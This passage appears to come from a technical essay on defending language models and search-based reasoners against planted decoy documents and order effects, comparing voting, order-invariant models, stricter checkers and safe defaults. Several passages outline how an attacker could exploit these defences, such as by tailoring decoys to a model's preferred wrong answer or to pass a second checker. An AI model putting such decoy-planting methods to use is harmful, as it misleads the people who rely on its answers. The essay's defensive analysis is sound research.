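None of these experiments included planted content, but a vote over mixed orders might fail even without it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly called more than half of the longest mixed-order puzzles unprovable. If it were equally likely to make this mistake on every such puzzle, a vote would make it more often than a single run.

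### When the runs make the same mistake

Real runs aren't independent, because they share a model, a question and usually documents. Suppose a planted document makes each run more likely to be wrong than right on 30 percent of questions, and each run is more likely to be right on the rest. By a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), the vote's error rate then approaches 30 percent, not zero, as the number of runs grows. Correlation also limits how much extra runs steady the result. If the correlation between any two runs is 0.2, 11 runs give about as steady a result as 3.7 independent ones, and no number of runs can do better than five independent ones.

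Runs can share a mistake even without an attacker. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to 198 graduate-level science questions. A majority vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for one model and 65.7 percent for the other. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent, because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on many. Even where the better model's answers agreed most, the majority was right only 52.5 percent of the time.

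Models often prefer one particular wrong answer to a question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that such preferences explained nearly all the agreement among wrong answers in five open-weight models. An attacker could look for questions where a model already tends towards a wrong answer, or make the decoy support the wrong answer the model prefers.

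Longer reasoning doesn't stop a model from repeating the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, the probability rose from 59 to 77 percent. But the models were also wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much as it did with reasoning off.

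Some of the agreement between runs comes from the answer's position. Althoubi cites a test from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) in which shuffling the answer options lowered the majority's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent, apparently because the runs had agreed partly on the answer's position rather than its content. Repeating the question with the options in the same order would not have revealed this.

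Rewording the question can also make the runs more varied. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026), answers to rephrased questions disagreed on 27.4 percent of questions, compared with 22.8 percent when the model answered the same wording repeatedly. Randomly changing individual characters raised disagreement to 37.8 percent but gave lower accuracy than rephrasing. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that varied prompts gave no further improvement on competition maths when the model already sampled its answers with enough randomness. Variety helps only if it reduces agreement on wrong answers more than agreement on right ones, and rewording the question does not remove a false document that every run reads.

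### Making the order irrelevant

Instead of running a model many times, developers can try to build one whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the options. Egressy and Stühmer did this with Set-LLM, which changes how a model reads a list of options. Set-LLM numbers the words of every option from the same starting point, so no option comes first, and it doesn't let the words of one option influence how the model reads another. They proved that the model gives the same output for every order.

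After extra training, the Gemma 2B version answered 65.0 percent of the science questions correctly in a single run. An ordinary model with the same training reached about 60 percent with a vote over all orders. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the researchers had to run the model at higher precision to stop rounding errors from bringing the order effect back.

Training on shuffled inputs is simpler but doesn't guarantee that order will have no effect. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a decision model whose answers to about 26 percent of choice questions depended on the order of the options. Training it on shuffled options worked as well as a vote over about four orders and added no computation at answer time. A redesign that reads the options in parallel reduced the share of order-dependent answers to 0.5 percent. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) proposes similar training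 for logic problems by shuffling independent premises.

The same idea works for documents. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models five retrieved documents in all 120 possible orders. The answers varied considerably, even when the document with the right answer always came first. The researchers used these answers to train the models to prefer the right answer, or to say "I don't know" if no document contained it. Across three sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 52.3 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 48.1 to 50.3 percent for Qwen3-8B.

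Training KataGo against one ring attack left it vulnerable to others. Training a model against reordering is easier, because five documents have only 120 possible orders and developers can sample all of them, whereas nobody can list every possible decoy. But this training protects only against reordering, so an attacker can still plant a persuasive document.

The order of options that a reasoner has already rejected can still affect its choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports tests on questions with 20 options, most of which the model had in effect ruled out. Rearranging only the ruled-out options changed 15.3 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as rearranging the serious candidates (14.0 percent). The proposed remedy is a runoff in which the model sees only the leading candidates. An attacker would then have to get a decoy into the runoff, because filler options could no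 longer affect the final choice.

### Not stopping at the first answer

The car buyer could protect himself by looking at ten more cars after finding one that qualifies, then choosing the best of all those he has seen. This works well when the first acceptable candidate is genuine but inferior, as with the product in the sponsored slot.

False decoys are harder to defend against. If there are *k* decoys and the reasoner examines *m* of the *k* + 1 branches in random order before deciding, it sees the correct conclusion with probability *m*/(*k* + 1). With nine decoys, examining five branches instead of one raises that probability from 10 to 50 percent. But the reasoner still has to recognise the correct conclusion. Suppose it picks the conclusion with the highest score, and the attacker knows how to make a decoy score highest. With one decoy, stopping at the first branch gives the correct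 answer half the time, while comparing the scores of both branches never does. Longer searches could hurt the planners with learned world models in a similar way.

Searching for rival conclusions is therefore most useful when it leads to a different kind of test. If two conflicting conclusions both pass the checker, the checker is unreliable, and the reasoner can ask a person or consult an independent source. More searching of the same kind may not expose this problem, as KataGo's losses at ten million visits showed.

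Voting systems have a similar problem, because their owners like to stop once one answer seems to be winning. Li and Li's safe rule is to stop only when the leading answer would still win if every remaining vote went to a rival. It makes no assumption about the remaining runs, so an attacker who influences them can't exploit the early stop. With 16 votes, the rule saved 28 to 30 percent of the runs and never changed the result, though it can never save more than half. Rules that stop when the leading answer will probably win saved more, but changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 results.

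A stricter checker helps more than a longer search if it catches most decoys. Suppose there are nine decoys, and a second test always passes the correct conclusion but independently rejects each decoy with 90 percent probability. If the reasoner checks the candidates in random order, its chance of accepting the correct conclusion rises from 10 to 65 percent. When Li and Li rejected answers that didn't contain exactly the 16 words from the original list, the accuracy of the vote on a new set of lists rose from 74.2 to 92.2 percent. The test corrected 69 results and made no correct result wrong. It can't reject a correct answer, but a decoy with the right words in the wrong order would pass it. An attacker who knows about a second test will design decoys to pass it, and if all nine do, the chance falls back to 10 percent.

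Finally, a reasoner can fall back on a safe default when it runs out of time or finds a conflict. The tournament program plays its part of a Nash equilibrium if its proof search fails. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option with probability one third, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But the program then only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, when it could have won every game.

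The guarantee applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, an opponent that doesn't play its part of the equilibrium may leave the program worse off, and if there are several equilibria, the two programs may choose different ones. Even when both programs play the same equilibrium, the default can leave them worse off than cooperating would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. With the payoffs in the earlier example, an attacker who makes two cooperative programs run out of time reduces their winnings from $10 each to $1 each.

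*Maya a1* suggests a less demanding fallback for language models, which is to decline to answer or ask again in a new order when confidence is low. This removed most of the unstable answers, but a minority of confident answers still changed with the order.

### Costs and failures compared

| Defence | Cost | Protection | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | About *b*^*d* candidates | Deeper decoys can't come first | A shorter decoy, or padding that lengthens the correct conclusion |
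| Levin's universal search | About 2^*l* × *t* steps | Extra programs can't take time from the correct one | A decoy that a shorter or faster program prints |
| Random order | Almost none | No position guarantees success for a decoy | More decoys, or repeated attempts |
| Random restarts | Several short runs | Escapes from unlucky starts | Inputs that are bad for almost every start |
| Faux-deterministic search | Moderately more checks | Repeated questions don't reveal a failing input | A leaked seed, or answers that are hard to check |
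| Vote over several orders | One run per order | Covering every order removes the order effect | Decoys that agree on one wrong answer |
| Order-invariant model | New design and training | Reordering has no effect, at the cost of one run | Persuasive false content |
| Search for rivals | A longer search | Finds better candidates than the first | Many decoys, or a final comparison that the attacker can fool |
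| Stricter checker | An extra test per candidate | Fewer decoys pass in any order | Decoys designed to pass the new test |
| Safe default | Lost opportunities | Limits the loss when the search fails | An attacker who gains by triggering the default |
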